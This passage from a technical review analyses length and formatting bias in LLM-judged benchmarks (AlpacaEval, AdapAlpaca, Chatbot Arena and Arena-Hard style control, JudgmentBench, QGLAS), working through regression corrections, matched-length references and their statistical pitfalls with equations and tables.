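AlpacaEval's tanh curve makes the problem worse for very long answers. The original Llama writes almost as much as the baseline, whose answers average 2,049 characters, so the fine-tuned model's answers were probably about 1,800 characters longer than the baseline's. If the standard deviation of the differences was 600, most of its answers were two to four standard deviations longer, and tanh maps that range to values between 0.964 and 0.999. With a coefficient of 0.8, the length term then varies by only 0.03, which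 moves a 50% chance of winning by less than one point. The term is so nearly constant that 805 judgments aren't enough to estimate its effect. If the standard deviation was 1,800 instead, most answers were between zero and two standard deviations longer, so the tanh values range from 0 to 0.96 and the coefficient is much easier to estimate.

When the data contain so little information, the result depends on Dubois and colleagues' penalty on the length coefficient. For a model whose answers are always long, the penalty probably leaves much of the judge's preference for length in the model term. The adjusted rate then stays close to the raw rate and is too high if the judge does favour length. The researchers suspected an error in this direction.

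An average increase of 1,883 characters doesn't show how the lengths were distributed. A minority of extremely long answers could produce it while many others stayed near the baseline's length. The adjusted rate may also have risen for other reasons. GPT-4 Turbo is both AlpacaEval's judge and the model whose answers the fine-tuned Llama learned to imitate, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. In a small test, Dubois and colleagues found that judges favour their own answers, but often by less than the differences between models.

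Some of the improvement may also have been real. MixEval-Hard mostly measures whether an answer is correct, so a model can write better chat answers without a matching gain there, and a point of accuracy isn't the same as a point of win rate. The results suggest that longer answers helped on some tasks. Accuracy rose from 60% to 84% on 22 school mathematics problems and from 48% to 73% on 16 harder ones, where writing out the steps can help, but it fell from 43.7% to 34.6% on 231 MMLU questions. The mathematics samples are tiny, but given this mix of gains and losses, part of the higher win rate could plausibly reflect better answers.

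### Errors in the coefficient work in both directions

In the worked example from the section on AlpacaEval, the long version of a model had a raw win rate of 50.0% and a scaled length difference of +0.5. The shortened version had a raw win rate of 36.4% and a length difference of −0.2. With the true coefficient of 0.8, both had a length-controlled win rate of 40.1%.

The regression has to match the raw rate, so an error in the coefficient $\hat\phi$ forces an opposite error in the model term. If $t$ is the scaled length difference, the estimated model term is

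$$\hat\theta = \log\frac{p_{\text{raw}}}{1-p_{\text{raw}}} - \hat\phi\, t$$

Suppose the regression estimates a coefficient of 0.4 for the long version. The model term becomes $0 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = -0.2$, and the adjusted rate is $\sigma(-0.2) = 45.0\%$. If it estimates 1.2 for the shortened version, the model term is $-0.56 + 1.2 \times 0.2 = -0.32$, and the adjusted rate is 42.1%. Both adjusted rates are higher than they should be.

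| Estimated coefficient | Long version | Shortened version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 45.0% | 38.2% |
| 0.8 (correct) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| 1.2 | 35.4% | 42.1% |

AlpacaEval fits each model separately, so any pairing of values from the two columns can occur. With a correct coefficient for the long version and 1.2 for the shortened one, the length fix appears to gain 2.0 points with no change in quality. With 0.4 for the long version and a correct coefficient for the shortened one, it appears to lose 4.9 points. The same error in both coefficients makes the fix appear to lose or gain almost 7 points, because one version is longer than the baseline and the other is shorter.

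The adjustment can therefore make a length fix look worse than it is, as well as better. If ordinary DPO produces answers that are nearly all long, the penalty on the coefficient will tend to inflate DPO's length-controlled win rate and hide a real improvement made by the fix. The truncation test showed the opposite error, with the adjustment inflating the win rate of damaged answers.

### Asking each model for longer and shorter answers

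*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* suggests prompting a model for shorter or longer answers when positivity does not hold. The paper doesn't test the idea, but the worked example shows how it could help. At a scaled difference of +0.5, the long version wins 50.0% of the time, which fits any coefficient as long as the model term is minus half of it. Suppose that researchers ask the same model for brief answers, that their scaled difference is −0.5, and that they win 31.0% of the time. The log-odds of the two raw rates are 0 and −0.8, so

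$$\theta + 0.5\,\phi = 0, \qquad \theta - 0.5\,\phi = -0.8$$

Only $\phi = 0.8$ and $\theta = -0.4$ satisfy both equations, which gives the correct adjusted rate of 40.1%.

This works only if asking for brevity changes nothing but length. If the brief answers also leave out useful content, which lowers their log-odds by another 0.2, they win 26.9% of the time. The equations then give a coefficient of 1.0 and an adjusted rate of 37.8%, which is too low for the long version. A strict limit can remove most of the content, as it did in the handwriting answers, so mild requests that bring answers close to the baseline's length are safer.

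The model must also follow the length instruction in the prompt. LIFT-DPO models mostly would, but the Llama 2 base model trained with ordinary DPO exceeded its length limits on two-thirds of prompts. Each extra instruction requires generating another 805 answers and judging them.

This problem is easy to check for, because the lengths of both sets of answers are already recorded. Anyone reporting a length-controlled win rate could also report what share of the model's answers are longer than the baseline's, shorter, or about the same length. For the fine-tuned Llama, those figures would show whether the researchers' suspicion about positivity was right.

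## Comparing answers of the same length instead of adjusting by regression

When few of a model's answers are close to the baseline's length, researchers can change the baseline's answers instead of asking the tested model for new ones. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (final version November 2025) does this in AdapAlpaca, a variant of AlpacaEval. The judge compares each tested answer with a reference answer in the same length range, so the score needs no length coefficient. This matches lengths on each prompt rather than only on average.

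### References in five length ranges

The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's usual baseline, write reference answers to the prompts in each of five word ranges: 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000. The judge compares each tested answer with the reference from the same range. For a 450-word answer, it uses the 400–600-word reference.

One prompt asks whether a short tweet is offensive. The tested model's answer ran to more than 575 words, and the judge preferred it to AlpacaEval's much shorter reference, while people preferred the reference. When the reference was replaced with one of more than 545 words, the judge and the people chose the same answer. But this comparison leaves out the short answer that people had preferred, and padding doesn't lower the tested model's score if the reference is equally padded.

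### Desirability and information mass

The case for matching rests on a theory of why longer answers win. The researchers split the quality $Q_e$ of an answer $z$ to a prompt $x$, as seen by an annotator $e$, into two parts:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \;\propto\; D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

The annotator, who can be a person or a judge, prefers the answer with the higher quality. Desirability, $D_e$, is the probability that the annotator accepts the answer. It depends on factors such as consistency and toxicity and, by definition, not on length. Information mass, $H_e$, is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length.

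They measure information mass as conditional entropy, using a method based on von Neumann entropy, which is high when the eigenvalues of a matrix are about equal and low when a few dominate. They use prompts to change desirability while keeping entropy about the same, and attribute the change in win rate to desirability without measuring it directly.

In the first experiment, GPT-4 Turbo wrote answers that were deliberately biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated details. These won far less than half the time against its ordinary answers, while answers written to be especially relevant or logical won more than half. The researchers also repeated each ordinary answer three times, which adds length but no information. The repeated answers won less than half the time, so GPT-4 Turbo does not favor answers that are longer only through repetition. They had a much higher win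 rate when Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, was the judge.

The second experiment varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers, with no instruction about desirability. Win rates rose with entropy, and the detailed answers won most often.

The experiments support the claim that both content and amount of information matter, but the formula is only rough. It adds a probability to an entropy without defining how much of one offsets a given amount of the other. The detailed answers may also have been better in ways that entropy does not measure. If the theory is right, longer answers win mainly because they give the reader more information, which weakens the case for calling the judge's preference for them a bias.

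### Tülu 2 before and after DPO

The research institute Ai2 developed the Tülu 2 models, whose gains from DPO shrank when the references matched in length. Its paper *Camels in a Changing Climate* had reported significant gains from DPO on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. It also cited the first Tülu paper's finding that output length correlated strongly with scores from model judges. The table gives the results for all three model sizes, with win rates in percent.

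| Size | Average words | AlpacaEval | Gain | AdapAlpaca | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.60 → 8.33 | 4.73 | 5.84 → 9.04 | 3.20 |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.35 → 10.82 | 6.47 | 8.07 → 13.17 | 5.10 |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.34 → 15.67 | 8.33 | 10.94 → 17.90 | 6.96 |

DPO made answers 39% to 45% longer. At every model size, its AlpacaEval gain is 1.4 to 1.5 points smaller when the reference answers are matched for length, so by this estimate 16% to 32% of the gain is associated with longer answers.

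Measuring the gain in percentage points makes the share associated with length look small, because every model starts from a higher win rate on AdapAlpaca, where the same improvement in odds adds more points. DPO multiplied the odds of winning by 2.3 to 2.7 on AlpacaEval and by 1.6 to 1.8 on AdapAlpaca. On the log-odds scale that AlpacaEval's regression uses, only 53%, 56% and 67% of the gain remains for the three model sizes, so between a third and almost half of it was associated with length.

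The length ranges could bias the estimate the other way. Before DPO, the 70B model's answers averaged 184 words, which falls in the lowest range, where references average 146. After DPO, its answers averaged 267 words, which falls in the next range, where references average 355. A typical answer was therefore longer than its reference before DPO and shorter afterwards, so AdapAlpaca may understate how much DPO improved the content.

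The paper gives no confidence intervals for these gains. If the errors in the four win rates were independent, the difference between the two gains would have a standard error of about 1.8 to 2.3 points. The actual standard error is probably smaller because both benchmarks use the same prompts. The difference also has the same direction at all three sizes, so the evidence that a length effect exists is stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

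### Matched references and the length-controlled rate

The researchers do not report length-controlled win rates for Tülu 2, so we don't know whether the regression would show the same gain from DPO. They do compare the two methods on answers that three models wrote under different prompts. The "enhanced" prompt asks for a detailed, relevant and logical answer. Twenty-five professionals and researchers in the technology industry judged the same pairs as GPT-4 Turbo did. The table shows the percentage of the time that people and GPT-4 Turbo preferred the tested answers.

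| Model | Prompt | Usual reference: people | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | Matched reference: people | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| | Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| | Enhanced | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Concise | 5.7 | 11.1 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| | Detailed | 46.1 | 50.8 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
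| | Enhanced | 53.5 | 56.5 | 42.6 | 51.6 | 50.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | Concise | 9.2 | 13.2 | 31.0 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| | Detailed | 45.5 | 42.7 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 38.9 |
| | Enhanced | 46.6 | 48.9 | 40.6 | 43.2 | 44.0 |

With the usual references, the length-controlled rate differs from people's votes by 13.6 points on average, and the researchers conclude that it has inherent problems. These votes are not a fair test of the regression, because the people may have favoured longer answers too.

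People's votes on pairs matched in length are a fairer standard, and the adjusted win rates differ from them by 8.3 points on average. Most of this gap comes from the concise answers, where the adjusted rates for Llama and Qwen are 18 and 22 points too high. The adjusted rate for GPT-4 Turbo's enhanced answers is 49.4%, no better than even, although people preferred them to matched references 58.9% of the time. Here the adjustment seems to have removed a real improvement along with the effect of length.

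The judge and the human raters differ by 0.7 to 1.2 points on all nine sets of matched pairs. In samples of about 800 prompts, chance alone would normally make nine such gaps vary more, so the result needs independent replication.

With the usual references, GPT-4 Turbo also scored concise answers higher than people did, by 4 to 5 points for every model. In this sample, people disliked short answers even more than the judge did, which counts against the idea that only automatic judges prefer long ones.

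### Lawyers' choices after the longer answer became the shorter one

Experienced professionals may also respond to length. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three intended levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate), following prompts that varied such things as depth, precision and completeness. The lawyers chose the answer with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. But that answer was the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, and excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones.

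To see how much length contributed, the researchers kept each excellent answer and had the model regenerate the weaker one at a new length. If the excellent answer has $w_E$ words and the weaker one $w_B$, the target is

$$T = 2w_E - w_B$$

For example, if the excellent answer has 2,000 words and the weaker one has 1,000, the new version of the weaker answer should have 3,000, making it 1,000 words longer than the excellent answer instead of 1,000 shorter. Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 such pairs, each a new version of a pair they had judged before. AlpacaEval's length-balanced win rate, by contrast, averages over different prompts.

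| Comparison | Judgments | Excellent preferred, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall drop is 26.7 points, with a 95% interval from 11.3 to 41.1. After the reversal, the lawyers preferred the answer intended to be lower in quality more often than not.

Yang and colleagues split the original advantage with a simple model. Let $L$ be the part associated with length and $Q$ the rest. The model assumes that reversing the lengths changes only the sign of $L$:

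$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Adding the equations cancels $L$, so the average of the two rates is the rate with no length advantage on either side:

$$0.5 + Q = \frac{0.703 + 0.437}{2} = 0.570$$

The length-balanced rate is therefore 57.0%. $L$ is 13.3 points, about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The model adds its effects to probabilities, but averaging log-odds instead gives a similar rate of 57.5%. Sampling error matters more, since the 95% interval for $Q$ runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points, which puts the balanced rate between just above 50% and about 63%.

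Yang and colleagues warn that the split does not separate length bias from useful content. A longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis, and regenerating an answer to fit a word count may change its quality in other ways. Suppose the extra words improved the weaker answers, and this alone cost the excellent answers 10 points in the second round. Then $Q$ would be 12 points and $L$ only 8.3, and the balanced rate should have been 62%. If the extra words were padding that the lawyers disliked, 57% would be too high.

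In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the answer of higher intended quality 64.0% of the time when the lengths differed least (3 to 337 words) and 65.7% of the time when they differed most (962 to 3,171 words). The similarity of these rates is some evidence against the idea that the lawyers simply valued every additional piece of analysis. They may have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was.

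### References written to a length differ in quality

AdapAlpaca relies on the assumption that GPT-4 Turbo answers equally well at every length, which the researchers list as a limitation. They also judged each set of references against the model's ordinary answers, which average 364 words.

| Word limit | Average words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
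| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The longest references win less often than references about 200 words shorter, so they are probably worse answers. A model that writes 900 words may therefore have an easier opponent than one that writes 700. The length-controlled rates don't establish how much worse the longest references are. Very few of them can be near the baseline's length, so positivity probably fails for them. The regression deducted 31 points from their win rate, which may well be too many. In the earlier case of the fine-tuned Llama, researchers suspected that the regression had deducted too few.

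The boundaries between ranges create another problem for testing length fixes. The judge compares a 201-word answer with a reference of about 355 words, but a 199-word answer with one of about 146. Against AlpacaEval's usual baseline, references in the longer range win 47.3% of the time and those in the shorter range win 20.7%. A fix that shortens many answers to just under 200 words can therefore raise a model's AdapAlpaca score because those answers are compared with weaker references. Lengths can also differ a lot within a range. For example, a 30-word answer and a 190-word reference count as matched. This may be why GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers won only 28.4% of their comparisons with references by the same model.

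Asking a model for a certain length can also change more than the length of its answer. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in a method that uses language models to rewrite answers so that a single attribute changes, such as sentiment. The rewrites also corrected typos, so comparing an original with its rewrite measured both changes at once. *RATE* therefore rewrites each rewrite to restore the original attribute and compares the two rewritten versions, which both have the typos corrected.

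In AdapAlpaca, only the reference is subject to a word limit, and in the lawyers' second round only the weaker answer was. Rewriting both answers would remove the side effects they share. But this method assumes that side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, which is doubtful for length because shortening an answer drops content and lengthening it has to add some.

### Matching answers that already exist

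Researchers can choose pairs of answers that already match in length instead of having answers written to a set length. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding research papers, took 300 questions, picked the three model answers closest in length for each, and asked people which was more correct and complete. The judge's ranking of the models correlated with the human ranking at about 0.9, but on individual pairs its agreement with people was only about 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. This approach needs answers from many models, but a test of one length fix has answers from only two.

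Two systems can be compared using only the prompts on which their answers have similar lengths. *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) did this for two methods of answering questions from retrieved documents, with a limit of 200 characters on the difference, fixed in advance. The new method's win rate fell from 57.4% to 50.0% on computer science questions, but only from 58.9% to 56.1% on materials science questions. The 95% interval for the matched computer science questions runs from 39.8% to 60.4%, so the result doesn't establish that the advantage vanished. With a limit of 50 characters, the rate dropped to 44.8%, but the tighter limit also changed the kind of answer being compared, because most of the remaining answers were too short to differ much in structure.

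It can be enough to look only at cases where length could not have helped. *SAGA* (2026), which presents a training method for Nordic language models, reports that native speakers preferred the trained model's Icelandic text to the original model's in 78% of judgments that were not ties, and in 77% when the trained model's text was no longer than the original's. For Danish, the rates were 70% and 76%. The length-restricted subsets contain only 19 and 14 pairs, and the texts average 10 to 16 words, so the result is weak evidence about chatbot answers several hundred words long. The same check would suit length-debiased models well, since their answers are usually the shorter ones.

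### Value that needs more words

Like the regression, matching answers by length removes the benefit of an answer that is longer because it contains more, and better references would not change that. A model that submitted GPT-4 Turbo's 146-word references as its own answers would score 50% on AdapAlpaca, and so would one that submitted the 708-word references. Compared with the same ordinary answers, however, the 146-word set wins 20.7% of the time and the 708-word set wins 71.2%. Some of that gap comes from the judge's bias toward length and some from useful information that the shorter answers leave out, and matching removes both.

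## Style control in Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard

AlpacaEval's regression and AdapAlpaca's matched references control only for length, but headings, bold text and lists can also influence a judge, and longer answers usually contain more of them. In August 2024, the group behind Chatbot Arena began correcting its human-vote ranking for formatting as well as length. The Arena-Hard benchmark applied the same correction to a language model's judgments.

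### The regression with four style features

Chatbot Arena gives each model a Bradley–Terry strength, and the difference between two strengths determines how often voters should prefer one model's answer. The version in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* adds four features to each comparison: the number of tokens and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists in markdown, the plain-text notation chatbots use for formatting. The probability that voters prefer model A's answer to model B's becomes

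$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalize}\Big(\frac{f_k^A - f_k^B}{f_k^A + f_k^B}\Big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ is the strength of model A (not DPO's constant), $f_k^A$ is the value of feature $k$ in its answer, and $\gamma_k$ is the style coefficient for that feature. The regression fits all strengths and style coefficients jointly to the recorded votes. The style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths, which predict how people would vote if both answers had the same length and formatting. *Arena-Rank*, the ranking code LMArena later released, still adds such features to the Bradley–Terry model for its style-controlled leaderboards.

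Dividing by the sum of the two lengths makes the length feature relative. In LMSYS's example, answers of 500 and 520 tokens are about equally long, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens are not, even though both pairs differ by 20 tokens. AlpacaEval's formula treats both pairs alike. The table adds a third pair and assumes a standard deviation of 200 tokens for AlpacaEval. It leaves out the Arena's final normalization, which only rescales the values.

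| Lengths in tokens | Difference | Arena | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 and 500 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 40 and 20 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 and 500 | 500 | 0.33 | 0.99 |

The Arena's ratio is also a tanh curve, but one that depends on the ratio of the lengths:

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b} = \tanh\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{a}{b}\Big)$$

The Arena's length feature therefore levels off much later for long answers. In the earlier example of the fine-tuned Llama with a standard deviation of 600 characters, AlpacaEval's length feature hardly varied, while the Arena's would range from 0.23 to 0.37 for the same answers. The wider range makes the effect of length easier to estimate, though it cannot replace missing comparisons at equal length.

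### Length mattered most to voters

The coefficients depend on which features the regression includes.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

LMSYS concludes that length was the dominant style factor and that markdown had secondary effects. If the normalization gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the time against an answer with the same formatting from an equally strong model. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large, probably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer.

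Small markdown coefficients can still change a model's rank. The next table gives ranks on the overall leaderboard.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Controlling for length alone moves Claude 3 Opus up two places, while controlling for markdown alone moves it up eight. How far a model moves depends on the style coefficients, how its style differs from its opponents', and how close its neighbours' scores are.

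LMSYS calls the analysis observational and warns that unmeasured factors may raise both length and quality. For instance, a worked explanation on a reasoning question makes the answer longer and can make it more accurate. The group said it hoped to run randomized trials, which could vary length or formatting independently of the rest of an answer.

### One set of coefficients for every model

All models share the same style coefficients $\gamma_k$. When a new model enters the Arena, the regression estimates its strength from its own votes but estimates the effect of length mostly from votes on other models. A model whose answers are always long can therefore get a usable length correction, even though AlpacaEval's separate fit for each model would have too little information to estimate one.

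Style control assumes that a given relative difference in length has the same effect for every model. One model may write longer answers because it explains more, and another because it repeats itself. Both get the same deduction for the same relative length, whether or not voters rewarded the extra text. Adding a new model can also slightly change every other model's score. AlpacaEval avoids this by fitting each model separately.

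For a length fix, sharing removes one source of error, because the long and short versions can no longer get different coefficients by chance. But if the shared coefficient is wrong for this particular model, the error affects the comparison directly. Let $\gamma$ be the true effect of length for both versions, $\hat\gamma$ the shared estimate, and $z$ each version's length feature, assumed to be the same for all its answers. The shorter version's apparent gain in log-odds, when nothing but length has changed, is

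$$(\hat\gamma - \gamma)\,(z_{\text{long}} - z_{\text{short}})$$

If the estimate is 0.2 too high and the length feature differs by 0.7, the fix appears to gain 0.14, or about 3.4 points at a win rate of 40%. As with AlpacaEval, an estimate that is too low makes the fix look harmful.

### Arena-Hard with a language model as judge

Arena-Hard uses a language model as the judge instead of human voters. To build version 0.1, Li and colleagues started with 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and languages other than English, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics whose prompts had a low average number of them, then sampled two prompts from each of 250 topics.

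The baseline is the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the judge is GPT-4 Turbo. The judge first writes its own solution, then compares the two answers on a five-point scale, so a clear loss counts more than a narrow one. It evaluates each pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 judgments per model.

The style regression has the same form as the Arena's, with one set of coefficients for all models, but it counts markdown elements per token instead of in total. A long answer with ten headings can have as many headings per token as a short one with two. The baseline's answers average 423 tokens, while those of the top models on the published leaderboard average more than 540, so the length control usually lowers a strong model's score.

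Li and colleagues tested the correction by instructing three models to go into as much detail as possible, use as much markdown as possible, use no markdown, or be chatty. The table shows the results for two of the models.

| Model | Instruction | Average tokens | Raw | Style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 606 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| | Detailed | 834 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| | Much markdown | 601 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
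| | No markdown | 522 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| | Chatty | 623 | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | None | 729 | 78.6 | 75.5 |
| | Detailed | 1,035 | 80.0 | 71.2 |
| | Much markdown | 793 | 74.5 | 69.3 |
| | No markdown | 574 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| | Chatty | 808 | 68.2 | 61.5 |

Asking Llama for detail raises its raw score by 9 points but lowers its style-controlled score by about 2. For all three models, the version without a style instruction has the highest controlled score, and the researchers conclude that nobody can game this score by changing length or markdown. The test supports that conclusion for simple instructions that add length and markdown. It does not cover a model trained to improve the controlled score or show that the correction is the right size.

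Llama's markdown version is about as long as the ordinary version and has almost the same raw score, so the judge gave little visible reward for the added formatting. After the style correction, however, it scores 6.8 points lower than the ordinary version. Either the instruction made the content worse and the formatting hid this from the judge, or the shared coefficients deducted too much. We can't tell which from the scores alone. The same deduction would favour a length fix that also strips formatting.

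Across 20 top models, Arena-Hard's style-controlled ranking has a Spearman correlation of 98.6% with Chatbot Arena's style-controlled ranking on difficult English prompts. The correlation is 94.9% when only the Arena ranking controls for style. This is good evidence that the judge and the voters agree more closely once style is removed from both rankings. It is weaker evidence that the remaining differences between models reflect quality, because both rankings use the same kind of regression. If both regressions deduct too much for useful detail, the rankings can agree even though both contain that error.

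Version 2 of Arena-Hard has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a summary of the benchmark's code repository. It uses GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 as the judge, again compares each model with a fixed baseline, and can control for style features such as answer length. Scores from versions 2 and 0.1 are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

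### Three scores for the same answers

*AlphaDPO* reports Arena-Hard results with no control, with length control and with full style control for DPO, SimPO and other training methods. "Better labels" again means labels from a stronger reward model.

| Model | Training | Raw | Length control | Style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Before preference training | 42.1 | 42.2 | 32.0 |
| | DPO | 58.8 | 55.6 | 43.9 |
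| | SimPO | 57.8 | 56.1 | 45.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Before preference training | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| | DPO | 31.2 | 32.0 | 31.9 |
| | SimPO | 32.6 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, better labels | DPO | 33.9 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| | SimPO | 33.6 | 34.0 | 28.5 |

The DPO version of Gemma loses 3.2 points with length control and another 11.7 points when the regression also includes markdown. The SimPO version of Llama, trained with the original labels, gains 0.9 points with either control. So formatting can matter more than length for a particular model on Arena-Hard, even though it had only a secondary effect on the Arena's voters overall.

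Gemma's drop is large mainly because the model already loses 10 points to style control before preference training. DPO's gain over that starting point shrinks from 16.7 points to 11.9, and about three-quarters of it remains on the log-odds scale. DPO leads SimPO by one point on the raw score and trails it by 1.1 points with style control. These differences are weak evidence of which method is better, since the confidence intervals for mid-range scores on Li and colleagues' leaderboard extend 2 to 3 points in each direction.

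With the better of the two sets of Llama labels, SimPO's raw Arena-Hard score is 1 point higher, but its style-controlled score is 5 points lower. DPO shows the same pattern, with a rise of 2.7 points and a fall of 5.8. The style-controlled declines conflict with AlpacaEval, where SimPO's length-controlled win rate rises from 43.8% to 55.6%. The two benchmarks use different prompts, but Arena-Hard's raw and style-controlled scores disagree even on the same prompts. The most likely reason is that the stronger reward model favoured formatted answers and training taught the model to produce them.

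*AlphaDPO* calls the length- and style-controlled win rates more reliable than the raw rate because they reduce the influence of verbosity and style. They do reduce it, but the results include no human votes to show which rate is closest to people's preferences. Headings can make a long technical answer easier to use, and style control discounts that benefit along with the appeal of formatting that merely looks good.

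The choice of score also affects tuning. The paper's method has a setting, $\alpha$, that controls how much the target margin varies between training pairs. As $\alpha$ increases, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval keeps rising, while the style-controlled win rate on Arena-Hard rises and then falls.

### QGLAS and overlapping intervals

*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses Arena-Hard version 2 to test QGLAS (quality-gated length advantage shaping), a length fix for reinforcement learning. During training, a model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. An answer's advantage $A_i$ is its score minus the average for the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

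QGLAS adds a bonus for brevity after computing the advantages, and only to answers that already have a positive one:

$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \lambda h_i, \qquad h_i = \frac{1}{0.5}\,\text{clip}\Big(\frac{L_{\text{ref}} - L_i}{L_{\text{ref}}},\, 0,\, 0.5\Big)$$

Here $L_i$ is the answer's length and $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the average length of the answers with a positive advantage. The clip function keeps the relative saving between 0 and 0.5. If the average is 1,000 tokens, an answer of 900 gets $h_i = 0.2$. The strength $\lambda$ averaged about 0.18 in training, so this answer's bonus would be about 0.04, on rewards between 0 and 1. The bonus is larger when the good answers have similar rewards, so brevity matters mainly between answers of about equal quality.

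Adding the bonus directly to the rewards would also change the group's average. If the average bonus were 0.05, an answer that scored 0.03 above average and earned no bonus would end up 0.02 below average, and training would discourage it. QGLAS avoids this because a bonus to one answer doesn't change the others' advantages and never turns a positive advantage negative.

The table compares QGLAS on Qwen3-4B with two earlier length fixes that change the rewards, GRLC and GR³, and with the same training without a length fix. The scores without length control are averages over three training runs. The token counts include the reasoning the model writes before its answer, so they don't show how much shorter the answers themselves became.

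| Training | Hard Prompts: tokens | Raw | Length-controlled | Creative Writing: tokens | Raw | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6,823 | 15.6 | 15.0 | 2,004 | 16.5 | 18.9 |
| No length fix | 7,149 | 21.0 | 16.6 | 2,638 | 48.2 | 46.2 |
| QGLAS | 5,379 | 20.4 | 17.3 | 1,723 | 50.5 | 48.3 |
| GRLC | 5,447 | 20.1 | 16.9 | 1,668 | 42.5 | 41.2 |
| GR³ | 5,296 | 17.1 | 14.1 | 1,774 | 45.5 | 44.5 |

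On Hard Prompts, QGLAS trails the model trained without a length fix by 0.6 points on the raw score and leads it by 0.7 after length control. The order reverses because the adjustment deducts 4.4 points from the model without the fix and only 3.1 from QGLAS. If the true length coefficient were less than about half the estimate, QGLAS would still be behind.

The bootstrap intervals run from 16.0 to 18.4 for QGLAS and from 15.2 to 18.0 for training without a length fix, so Weng and colleagues do not call the difference statistically significant. They claim only that QGLAS stays close to training without a length fix and beats the other two fixes. If these are 95% intervals with independent errors, QGLAS could be anywhere from about 1.2 points worse to 2.5 points better. The range is probably narrower, because both models answered the same prompts.

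The raw deficit is small but consistent. QGLAS trailed by 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 points in the three pairs of runs with matching random seeds, and by 0.9 points on GLM-4.7-Flash, a larger model trained only once. The deficit could plausibly reflect a slight real loss on these prompts, a slight length bias in the judge, or both.

Length control has a larger effect on the measured gain from reinforcement learning itself. Training without a length fix raised the Hard Prompts score by 5.4 points before length control, but by only 1.6 points after it. Most of this gain was therefore associated with longer answers, leaving little adjusted gain for a length fix to preserve.

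On Creative Writing, QGLAS leads by 2.3 points before length control and 2.1 after it. The raw lead is the better evidence, as it needs no estimated coefficient and appeared with all three seeds. Oddly, the adjustment does not widen the lead, even though QGLAS's total output is 35% shorter. Perhaps most of the reduction was in the reasoning, and the answers the judge compared were similar in length.

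Creative Writing also contributes most to the study's main result, that QGLAS keeps 102% of the quality gain from reinforcement learning with 32% fewer tokens, averaged over three benchmarks. On Hard Prompts, QGLAS keeps 88% of the raw gain. The third benchmark, IFBench, tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. Scores on it fell from 29.2 to 26.9 in training without a length fix and to 26.0 with QGLAS.

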